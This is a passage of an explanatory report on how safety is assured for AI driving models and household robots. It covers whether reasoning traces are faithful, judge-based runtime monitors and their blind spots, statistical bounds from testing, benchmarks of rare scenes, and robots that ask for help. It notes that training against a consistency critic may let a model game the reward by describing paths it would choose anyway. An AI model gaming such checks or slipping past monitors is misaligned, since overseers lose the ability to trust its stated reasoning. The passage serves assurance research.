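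Alpamayo 1.5's trace is probably one of several influences on its path, and usually a smaller one than the images. Suppose a car drives into a flooded street after generating the sentence "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear." If the car uses Alpamayo 1.5, the sentence is a reasonable lead on the cause, which an investigator can test by correcting the sentence, rerunning the model on the same images and checking whether the car stops. If it uses ORION, the investigator could learn almost nothing about the cause from the sentence.

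### The trace as a specification

Testers have no written requirement for an unforeseen scene, but the model's reasoning trace can partly serve as one. The trace describes what the car should do in that scene, and a runtime monitor can check whether the car's path matches it. A mismatch is a warning whether or not the trace caused the path.

Yu and colleagues examined how well this works on 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, chosen to cover many kinds of scenes and maneuvers. They first judged the traces without looking at the paths. A trace counted as reliable if its claims about the scene were correct, its maneuver was safe, and its reasons supported the maneuver. Fifty of the 150 traces failed, and 43 of those described the scene incorrectly, for example by citing a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane.

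Traces were most reliable in routine driving. About four in five were reliable for lane keeping, compared with 16 of 42 for lane changes and three of eight for yielding. The sample contains few truly strange scenes, but the pattern suggests that traces may be unreliable there too, because they were least reliable where the model had to infer something that wasn't directly visible.

Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 came with a path that didn't match the reasoning. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). If matching had nothing to do with safety, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 1,000 tries. The numbers are small, though, and one person labeled most of the pairs.

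The monitor uses a second AI model, the judge, to score how well the trace and the path match. Since bends in the road can look like lane changes, one version of the monitor also gives the judge the car's distance from the center of the lane, taken from a detailed map. The table shows how many of the 26 mismatches each judge caught and how many of the 74 matching pairs it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Path only: caught / wrongly flagged | With lane position: caught / wrongly flagged | Median time with lane position |
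|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 / 15 | 21 / 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 / 16 | 21 / 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 / 28 | 23 / 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 / 28 | 23 / 22 | 0.10 s |

Every judge did better when given the car's lane position, mainly because it raised fewer false flags. Opus 5.5's false flags fell from 15 to 4, which is further evidence that a direction test without lane position overstates how often Alpamayo's actions contradict its stated reasoning. But the lane position comes from a map, which may be wrong in a construction zone or on a closed freeway, where the check matters most.

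Only Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of writing text, was roughly fast enough to check every plan of a model that plans ten times a second. It also wrongly flagged the most pairs. A slower judge could check some of the plans, since each plan covers several seconds, but a judge that takes 30 seconds would warn too late to be useful.

As a warning of danger, the best version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Most of its alarms were therefore false, and the share of false alarms would be far higher on an ordinary road, where unsafe paths are rarer than the one in eleven in this sample. Waiting for two flags in a row helps somewhat. With Qwen as the judge, this raised the share of flags that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. An alarm like this could reasonably prompt the car to plan again or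 save the moment for review, but it shouldn't stop the car in traffic.

The monitor also depends on removing unreliable traces first. People did this by hand in this study, and nobody has shown that a car can do it while driving. Of the 150 pairs, 17 had unsafe paths, and eight of those were excluded from the test because their traces were unreliable. Two more matched their traces, so a consistency check would not flag them. Such a check would also miss a car driving into deep water if its trace described the road as clear, because the path would match the trace.

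### Training for faithfulness

Developers can also try to correct the problem through training. Foutter and colleagues first tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning already does this by comparing Alpamayo's outputs on 200 scenes before and after such training. Its paths often improved while its reasoning traces stayed the same or got worse, so better driving did not indicate better reasoning.

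They then built a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that checks five links in a trace. The description must fit the images, the justification must follow from the description, and the chosen maneuver must follow from the justification. The path must carry out the maneuver and fit the justification. During training, a driving model received rewards for passing these checks and for staying close to the recorded path.

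The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. A trace counts as consistent only if all five links hold.

| What the training rewarded | Path error | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths only | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

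Compared with rewarding accurate paths alone, the critic raised the share of consistent traces by 18 percentage points but also increased path error by about 4%. That loss of accuracy seems modest, though nearly four traces in ten still failed at least one check. The gain over rewarding agreement with expert reasoning was only four points, and that method was better at making descriptions fit the images. Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels from which Pinocchio learned and graded the final traces, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular standard of consistency.

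Foutter and colleagues hoped that faithful reasoning would help most in rare situations. They used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio got both its trace and its path right in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, too few to show that one model is better, though they describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. More importantly, every model failed in more than 90% of the scenes, although the artificial images may have made the test harder than real driving.

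Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the trace. Training against a critic may even encourage this, since a model can earn the reward by better describing a path it would have chosen anyway. A developer who trains a model this way would still have to edit its traces and check whether the car's path changes to match.

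## How much testing supports a claim about rare events

A car whose stated reasons match its driving can still drive badly, so a company also needs evidence that the whole car is safe. The most obvious evidence is a long record without a serious crash, and a short calculation shows how much that proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance, *p*, of causing a death in every mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

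e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were above 3/n, the car would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing the test without a death. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the exact version of this formula to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. An autonomous car would have to drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound after one event is 4.74/n.

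Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement with 95% confidence. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury is enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

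The rule works for any series of independent trials. If a car correctly handles 300 intersections where an officer is directing traffic, its error rate in such scenes is probably below 1%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, it would have to handle 30,000 such intersections correctly. For a scene that occurs once in 10 million miles, even 300 encounters would take three billion miles, or about 29 years at two million miles a week.

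These calculations assume that the car stays the same. At two million miles a week, 275 million miles takes more than two and a half years, and a company will update its software many times in that period. Strictly speaking, each update resets the count to zero, because the miles are evidence only about the software version in use at the time. Waymo's school-bus failures, for example, followed an update.

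Discarding all the miles driven before an update seems too strict when the update is small. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock, argues for measuring how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from their other precautions. Later work by the same group extends this approach to changes in the car or its use. But the result depends heavily on the starting confidence. If a team thinks there is a 5% chance that an update introduced a serious fault, no number of old miles can make the team more than 95% confident in the new version. It is also harder to argue that an update to a language model is small, since fine-tuning the model for one task can change its behavior in others.

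### What the largest fleets have shown

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, and compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which covers far more miles.

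| | IIHS study | Waymo's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, through June 2026 |
| Comparison group | 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places | Human drivers on surface streets, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives |
| Crashes that people would normally report to police | 68% lower | Not in the main results |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower | 82% lower |
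| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not in the main results | 95% lower |

*Autonomous Advancement*, in Collision Repair Mag, reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, so chance alone could move it by about a quarter in either direction, but that is far too little to explain the difference.

The comparison took a lot of judgment because companies must report even minor driverless crashes to NHTSA, while people often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore read each report and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they kept 22% of the 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was on. If they excluded too many, Waymo looks safer than it is. But many people fail to report crashes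 that a reasonable person would report, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Teoh and colleagues say their results apply only to the vehicles they studied. They couldn't calculate rates for Zoox or Cruise because Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage.

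Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, but this doesn't complete their test. The formula applies to a record without failures by one unchanged system, and Waymo's software changed over the several years these miles span. Waymo also groups deaths with serious injuries, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. The record covers five metropolitan areas, but by July 2026 the company was operating in more than ten cities and adapting its newest system to another vehicle.

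Waymo's published figures imply that its cars have had about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers in the conditions where they have driven most.

That average is very weak evidence about how the cars would handle a new kind of event. Suppose Waymo's cars meet a certain situation once in 100 million miles, and it always ends in a serious crash. The fleet would have met it two or three times so far. Its rate of serious crashes would be about 0.02 per million miles instead of 0.01, still some 90% below the human rate of 0.21.

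Many failures never appear in crash statistics. For example, a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* points out that Waymo had already reported 100 million driverless miles when the San Francisco blackout stalled hundreds of its cars.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A plain tally of past scenes gives no probability to types that haven't occurred yet, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. Their solution, which *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes, is to count the types that have occurred exactly once. If there are *N₁* of them among *n* observations, then

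chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁/n.

Suppose a fleet encounters 200 unusual scenes a week. After ten weeks, engineers have sorted 2,000 scenes into types, and 120 types have occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual scene is of a new type is about 120/2,000, or 6%. The engineers should therefore expect about 12 scenes of new types in the following week.

This works because any of the 2,000 scenes can be treated as the next one seen after the other 1,999. A scene picked at random would be new only if its type occurred once, and the chance of picking such a scene is 120 in 2,000. The estimate is slightly off because it applies after 1,999 scenes, not 2,000. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

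The 6% is the total for all unseen types. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) separates that total from the probability of any particular unseen event. If engineers had named burst water mains in advance and found none among the 2,000 scenes, the rule of three would put burst mains below 0.15% of odd scenes. Unseen types can each be that rare and still be fairly common as a group.

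A type of scene that has occurred only once is also not well tested. Even if a car handles ten scenes of a type without an error, its failure rate in such scenes could still be as high as 26%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing method to estimate what share of the situations a system will meet have fewer examples than a minimum the engineers choose.

The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a type. If they treat flooded roads by day and by night as different types, more types will have occurred only once, and the estimate will be higher. If they treat every scene as unique, the estimate is 100%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more practical definition, in which a failure is new if the developer's existing fixes would not deal with it. By that definition, the flood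 in Atlanta was new, because Waymo's fix for San Antonio didn't prevent it.

A team that keeps checking its estimate and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky streak, even if each check would have been sound by itself. Li and colleagues therefore also derived an upper bound that holds at every moment of the test with a chosen overall confidence, such as 95%. When they tried it on records of AI coding agents, it took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%, a limit far too high for a car.

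### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that more driving may not solve the problem. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
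| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing the kinds seen | Far more than a million, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

In the second case, the company drives a billion miles and fixes about a thousand problems, but the car is only 1% better. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many rare kinds of problem that together they make up much of the risk.

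Before the fixes, the two cars would have the same safety record, about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but their Good–Turing estimates would differ. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind would have occurred several times, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be 99%. If a company publishes its mileage and crash rate but not how often its failures repeat, readers can't tell which case applies.

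Nobody knows how heavy the tail of real driving is, and Koopman put a question mark on his slide about it. One reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Just 100 elements can form 161,700 different groups of three. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The objects are nearly the same, but a car should wait for the worker to turn the sign around.

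However, the argument is weak because it assumes that each fix helps with only one kind of surprise. A car that learns to slow down whenever it is unsure may handle thousands of kinds better, including many that nobody has seen. Developers hope that a language model's general knowledge will help in the same way. As Koopman agrees, the aim is to make the remaining risk low enough, not to eliminate every surprise. A reply in *What's hard about long tails*, a LessWrong forum discussion, similarly argues that testing can still make a system reliable enough, depending on the field.

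Koopman doubts that this will happen soon for robotaxis. He expects companies to need remote human helpers for at least a decade, and warns that robotaxis will encounter more rare events as companies deploy more of them in more cities. He also says retraining a car on a known problem may not fix it, citing the Austin school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

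### When the city, the season or the software changes

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that observations are independent and that future driving resembles past driving, and either assumption can fail.

A new city has its own road layouts, customs and weather. Ten weeks of summer scenes would give too low an estimate of new types just before the first snow. The observations also aren't independent when one event affects many cars. If a blackout stops 300 cars, the company has 300 records but has learned about only one blackout. Counting those records separately would make the list of odd scenes look more complete than it is.

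Li and colleagues show how to correct for a change in conditions when the size of the change is known. Suppose rain made up 10% of the test encounters but will make up 30% in the new city. Each new failure in the rain then counts three times, and each one in dry weather counts 0.78 times (0.7/0.9). The correction can't help with snow if the test city had none, because there are no failures in snow to multiply. It also can't help with situations nobody has listed, since nobody knows how much more common they will be.

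They also point out that no bound chosen before the test can be useful for every possible tail. For any number of miles a regulator picks, the tail could be so heavy that nearly all the failures are still unseen when the test ends. The regulator would have to look at what the test found, including how many failures occurred only once.

A list of odd scenes remains useful after a software update because it mostly describes the world, while a list of failures describes only the version that was tested. A company can therefore keep its recordings of rare scenes and run each new version on them, which is much quicker than driving another 275 million miles.

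### Two benchmarks made of rare scenes

Researchers have recently published collections of such recordings. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometers per hour. Each has video from six cameras and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck.

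Most tests of a planned path measure how far it is from the path one expert driver took. This works poorly in unusual scenes, where there may be several good responses. A car can sensibly pass an obstacle on the left or wait behind it, but a test with one expert path would count one of those choices as a large error. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) gives this problem as the reason for building its dataset.

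Wagner and colleagues instead compare each planned path with several reference paths. A path like the expert's gets 10 points, a path at the wrong speed gets 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction gets 4. A path that leaves the road without crashing gets 1, and one that crashes gets 0. Paths in the first three categories can lose up to two points for jerky or winding driving. None of the models in the table had trained on the collection. The last column shows the score after the researchers removed the model's reasoning or hid it from the part that produces the path.

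| Model | Score out of 10 | Without its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| DMAD | 3.52 | Doesn't reason |
| UniAD | 3.29 | Doesn't reason |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| Epona | 2.74 | Doesn't reason |

Three of the four reasoning models that Wagner and colleagues tested scored higher than every model without reasoning. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored below two of the models without reasoning. The paper concludes that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenes, but removing the reasoning changed the scores very little, and three of the four models improved slightly. The advantage of the better reasoning models must therefore come mostly from something else, such as their size, their training data or what they learned from being trained to explain their driving.

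They also turned each model's stated actions into a path, using a simple model of how a car moves. This raised the scores of eight of the ten models tested, mostly those that had planned badly, but lowered the scores of both Alpamayo models by nearly 0.4 points. They take the gains as evidence that the reasoning is often better than the driving. But some of the weaker models had simply copied the car's past path as their plan, and almost any drivable path would improve on that, which may explain part of the gain.

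A safety case would need the number of crashes, which the average score does not show. A model that always ignored its instruction but drove safely would average 4, and so would one that drove perfectly in 40% of scenes and crashed in the rest.

The second benchmark, *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from drives logged by Motional, a driverless-car company, in cities including Las Vegas and Boston. Google's Gemini rated the difficulty of each candidate clip, and human experts checked those it rated 5 or higher out of 10. A clip qualified only if something unusual made the car change what it did.

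The clips come with explanations of where things are, why the car acted as it did, and what would have happened if it had acted differently. Huang and colleagues trained versions of one model, nuVLA, on the same clips with different explanations. They scored the planned paths out of 100, using the formula

score = collision × road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded path).

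The first two terms measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions and stays on the road. They multiply the other terms, so smoothness can't make up for a crash.

| What nuVLA learned from | Writes reasoning while driving | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths only | No | 64.98 |
| Paths and explained decisions | No | 70.91 |
| Paths and explained decisions | Yes | 70.23 |
| Paths and all three kinds of explanation | No | 73.09 |

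Training on explanations helped the model considerably. Writing out its reasoning while driving increased the time per plan from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds and slightly lowered its score. A carmaker could therefore get much of the benefit by using language only in training.

That fits the KITScenes results but may not be true of every model. Alpamayo R1, for example, planned somewhat better with a full trace in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's test. The result probably depends on how the developer trained the model to use its own text.

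### Planned paths and actual driving

Both benchmarks are open-loop, so they don't show what would have happened if the car had followed the plan. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that open-loop testing can't show how a car deals with people who react to it, how it recovers from a mistake, or how small errors build up.

Wagner and colleagues used scenarios from the Bench2Drive simulator tests to check how well their scores predict closed-loop results. Their score had a correlation of 0.59 with the closed-loop driving score, where 1 would be a perfect match. The usual measure, distance from an expert path, had a correlation of −0.45, which is negative because larger errors went with worse driving. Their score is the better predictor, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in closed-loop results (0.59 squared is 0.35). They call this a good correlation, which is fair for comparing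 research models, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that a particular car is safe.

There is little closed-loop evidence that reasoning helps in rare scenes. The reasoning model did better in NVIDIA's simulator tests of Alpamayo, but the tests couldn't separate the effect of writing the reasoning from the effect of having trained on it.

### What a simulator can prove

A simulator can run scenes that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road, such as Waymo's generated tornado. It can also run each one thousands of times with small changes. But the risk on real roads depends on two things for each type of scene *i*, how often the car meets it, *fᵢ*, and how often the car then fails, *qᵢ*:

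risk per mile = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

Simulation can help estimate the failure rate in each kind of scene, but the frequencies of those scenes have to come from the real world, because engineers choose how many tornadoes to simulate. Koopman objects that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of, so the sum leaves out scenes that nobody listed. A generative simulator might produce scenes its developers didn't specifically ask for, but it also learned from data and may leave out the same things as the driving model.

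The failure rates are useful only if the simulator is realistic enough. Wagner and colleagues note that images from CARLA, the simulator that Bench2Drive runs on, differ greatly from real camera images. Simulators that learn to reconstruct real scenes look better, but they need a lot of computing power and can produce visual errors. Realistic images also aren't enough, because a generated flood could look perfect while the water has the wrong depth or the tires have the wrong grip.

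The most direct way to show that a simulator is credible is to recreate real drives in it and check whether the simulated car behaves as the real one did. Engineers can also check parts of the simulator separately, for instance whether the car detects as many pedestrians in simulated rain as in real rain, or takes the same distance to stop. Wagner and colleagues' correlation of 0.59 is between their score and a simulator's results, so it doesn't show whether the simulator matches real driving.

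The number of real drives available for comparison limits what simulated tests can show. Suppose a car handles all of 30,000 simulated floods. By the rule of three, its failure rate in the simulator is probably below 1 in 10,000. But if the company has recordings of only 50 real floods, and the simulator gave the right result for all 50, the same rule implies that the simulator could still be wrong for up to 6% of real floods. The car could fail in all of those. Running another million simulated floods would not change this. For tornadoes, there may be no real drives to compare with.

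### From listed rarities to unlisted ones

How well a benchmark of rare scenes predicts a model's performance on rare scenes that nobody has listed depends partly on how the benchmark's makers chose its scenes. For the nuReasoning benchmark, Gemini selected candidate clips from front-camera video, and experts reviewed only the clips that it rated as difficult. If Gemini rated a scene as easy, such as a clear road where an officer's signal had changed the rules, the scene could have been dropped before any expert saw it. The benchmark may therefore contain too many scenes of the kind that vision-language models can interpret.

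The published results also suggest that training on similar scenes matters a great deal. Alpamayo 1.5 easily beat UniAD and AutoVLA on KITScenes, where none of the three had trained. On nuReasoning, Alpamayo came last with 50.45, but UniAD and AutoVLA had trained on the benchmark's own clips and Alpamayo had not. Alpamayo's collision score was about as good as theirs, and it lost most of its points for driving less like the recorded car. Even so, either ranking alone would give the wrong idea of how the models compare.

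Huang and colleagues tested transfer more directly. nuVLA scored 52.63 on nuReasoning when trained on NAVSIM, an older dataset with more ordinary driving, compared with 64.98 when trained on nuReasoning's own recorded paths. They note that differences in cameras and other equipment may explain part of the gap.

A better test would leave out whole types of scene. Engineers could train a model on everything except floods, test it on floods, and then repeat this for fires, closures and each of the other types. The sample size is then the number of types, because a thousand clips of floods provide little evidence about fires. Bench2Drive has 44 types of scenario. If a model handled each type when that type was left out of training, then by the rule of three it could still fail on about 7% of other types. To get below 1%, the engineers would need about 300 types. Even this assumes that the listed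 types are a random sample of all types, but they are the ones that people thought of. The engineers also can't be sure that the web data a language model was first trained on contained no floods.

A fleet can avoid part of this problem by recording how its cars handle each new type of scene the first time they meet it, because nobody chose those scenes in advance. The fleet in the earlier example meets 12 new types a week, so it would collect 300 first encounters in about six months. If the cars handled all of them safely, the failure rate on first encounters would probably be below 1%. About 6% of odd scenes are new, so fewer than 0.06% of odd scenes would be both new and mishandled, or at most about one every eight weeks for the whole fleet.

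This evidence would still cover only one version of the software, in the cities and seasons where it drove. The company would also have to find the first encounters that nobody noticed, including those in which the car drove on as usual. Neither Waymo's public crash figures nor the IIHS study includes such a count.

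## Robots in factories, homes and public places

There is much less safety data on general-purpose robots than on driverless cars. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, collect what the makers have reported, including more than 1.25 million hospital deliveries by a robot called Moxi. That figure counts completed deliveries, not injuries or the hours the robots spent near people, so nobody can compare it with a human benchmark. It is also weak evidence of how safely a robot would cook.

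Eide and Holt's company, Wybe Labs, is drafting a certification scheme for robots. Under their proposal, a robot could be allowed to work with limited supervision in a place like a care home after 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. But a robot with that record could have a true rate of almost 1.2 per 100 hours (4.74/400), nearly five times the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit would take 1,200 hours without any intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated their numbers. They would also require a new record when a robot moves from an institution to a private home, which seems right given how much homes differ.

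### What the road provided

A robotaxi passenger gives a destination, but someone at home might tell a robot to "tidy up", and the robot has to work out what that includes.

Traffic law also gives every car in a city the same rules, but households have no common set of rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to cut a table leg with a chainsaw. A construction robot demolishing a wooden structure should probably obey, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table should not. It can also be unclear who has the authority to instruct a robot. Eide and Holt imagine a care-home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." They want the robot to decline politely, call a nurse and record the exchange.

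The following-distance formulas for cars work because a car should never touch anything. A robot that hands someone a cup has to touch the cup and come within reach of the person, so engineers limit its speed and force instead. Those limits don't cover every danger, since a slow and gentle robot can still give hot coffee to a child, an example from Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*

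Robots also fail at ordinary work far more often than cars do. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the success rates Google DeepMind published for its newest robot model. With that model, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked things up from a table in 68.4% of attempts, picked them up from the floor in 45.7%, and tied a trash bag in 44%. An assurance team therefore has to plan for frequent failures in familiar tasks as well as for rare situations.

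### A bowl of soup, from instruction to fallback

Suppose someone tells a humanoid robot, "Heat the soup and bring it to me." Many robots split this kind of job between two models. In the Gemini Robotics 2 family, a vision-language model (VLM) called Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The VLM might plan to choose a bowl, pour in the soup, microwave it and carry it to the table.

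A robot can check a safety condition before each step. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes IS-Bench, which tests robots this way in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks. Some conditions must hold just before an action, and others only at the end of the task. For a robot that heats soup, the bowl must not be metal when the microwave starts, and the path must be clear when the robot begins to walk. The method's weakness is that someone has to write each condition in advance.

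If a toddler runs in while the robot is carrying the soup and the robot cuts its own power, it may drop the soup and fall over. Eide and Holt instead propose a fixed sequence in which the robot secures what it is holding, announces that something is wrong, moves to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. Here it would first put the bowl down somewhere the child can't reach.

Every step except the waiting requires power or some understanding of the scene. The nearest flat surface, for example, might be a hot stove.

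### Robots that ask which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) starts from an ambiguous instruction. A person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The paper introduced the idea of a robot that asks for help under a statistical guarantee, using a method called KnowNo.

The language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and its probability for each letter serves as a confidence score. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias toward short answers, because longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities.

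The threshold for asking comes from conformal prediction, the method that also sets alarm thresholds for monitors. Ren and colleagues use 400 example scenarios with known correct answers. Each gets the score

κ = 1 − f,

where *f* is the model's confidence in the correct option. Suppose the robot's owner wants the right step at least 85% of the time. The 400 examples might happen to be easy ones, so to be 99% sure of reaching 85%, the engineers have to aim for about 89%. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 357th as the threshold, *q*. The robot then keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − *q*.

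If *q* is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a confidence of 0.2 or more. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, the robot uses it without asking.

If each step of a ten-step task had an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole task would succeed only about 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score each example task by the model's lowest confidence in any of its correct steps, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

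In tests with simulated and real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen success levels with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. The amount of help is more informative than the success levels, because a robot that asked about everything would also satisfy the guarantee.

The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and new scenarios resemble the calibration examples. It covers whether the robot chooses the step the person wanted, even if that step is unsafe. If the person answers "the metal bowl", the robot can put it in the microwave and still count as successful. The guarantee also covers only planning, so the robot could still drop the bowl.

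An 85% success rate may be fine for errands but is far too low for safety. To be 99% sure of a 99.9% success rate, the engineers would need about 4,600 calibration scenarios, even if they set *q* to the highest calibration score. The robot would probably ask for help very often with a threshold that loose.

None of this covers unfamiliar tasks. Option E helps only if the model recognizes that its other options may all be wrong. DeepMind's newer ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests that kind of judgment more directly. According to Parada, it measures whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible, refuse unsafe tool calls and ask for human help when it is uncertain. A good score would be useful evidence but would not extend KnowNo's guarantee to new tasks.

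### A soft toy on a hot stove

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term semantic safety for common-sense constraints such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. There are too many of these constraints to list. Putting the toy on the stove is dangerous because of what the objects are, even if the robot moves gently and accurately and touches no one.

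Their ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognize such dangers. For part of it, they had a VLM suggest dangerous changes to ordinary images of homes and offices, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator made the changes, and the VLM wrote instructions that would be good or bad in the new scenes. Other questions came from hospital injury reports. The test sets contain 2,273 actions or instructions, and people labeled about half of them.

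The same process produced "constitutions", which are sets of plain-language rules that engineers put in the robot's prompt. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement may be a matter of taste, because the labels record what people found undesirable and not only what would injure someone. An automatic procedure for amending the rules raised another constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. A family could edit the rules to suit its home, but the same model would still have to interpret them.

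ASIMOV-2.0, by Jindal and colleagues, adds video and the physical limits of particular robots. The table gives results for leading models from September 2025.

| Task | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scene | 319 scenes | 92.3% correct, average of three top models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | Same scenes | 74% correct for top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% |
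| Point only to objects the robot can safely handle | 164 images | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models showed broad knowledge of danger in text but were worse at judging actions and scenes. GPT-5's accuracy in recognizing risks was 40% lower for video than for text. The timing result is hard to interpret because Jindal and colleagues kept videos for which the human answers had a standard deviation of up to one second, twice the half-second margin they allowed the model.

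In the pointing task, a rule might be that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kilograms. DeepMind trained a model on just 200 examples in which the reasoning listed every object and whether it satisfied the rule before any pointing. The trained model broke the rules less often than any major model. A model could get a perfect score by pointing at nothing, but the training had no significant effect on pointing accuracy, so the low rate of violations did not come simply from pointing less often.

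Eide and Holt use these violation rates as evidence that leading models would mishandle the insulin request. That goes too far, since pointing at objects that are too heavy or too hot is very different from judging who may authorize medication. The figures were also out of date by the time they published. Utomo lists DeepMind's newer results:

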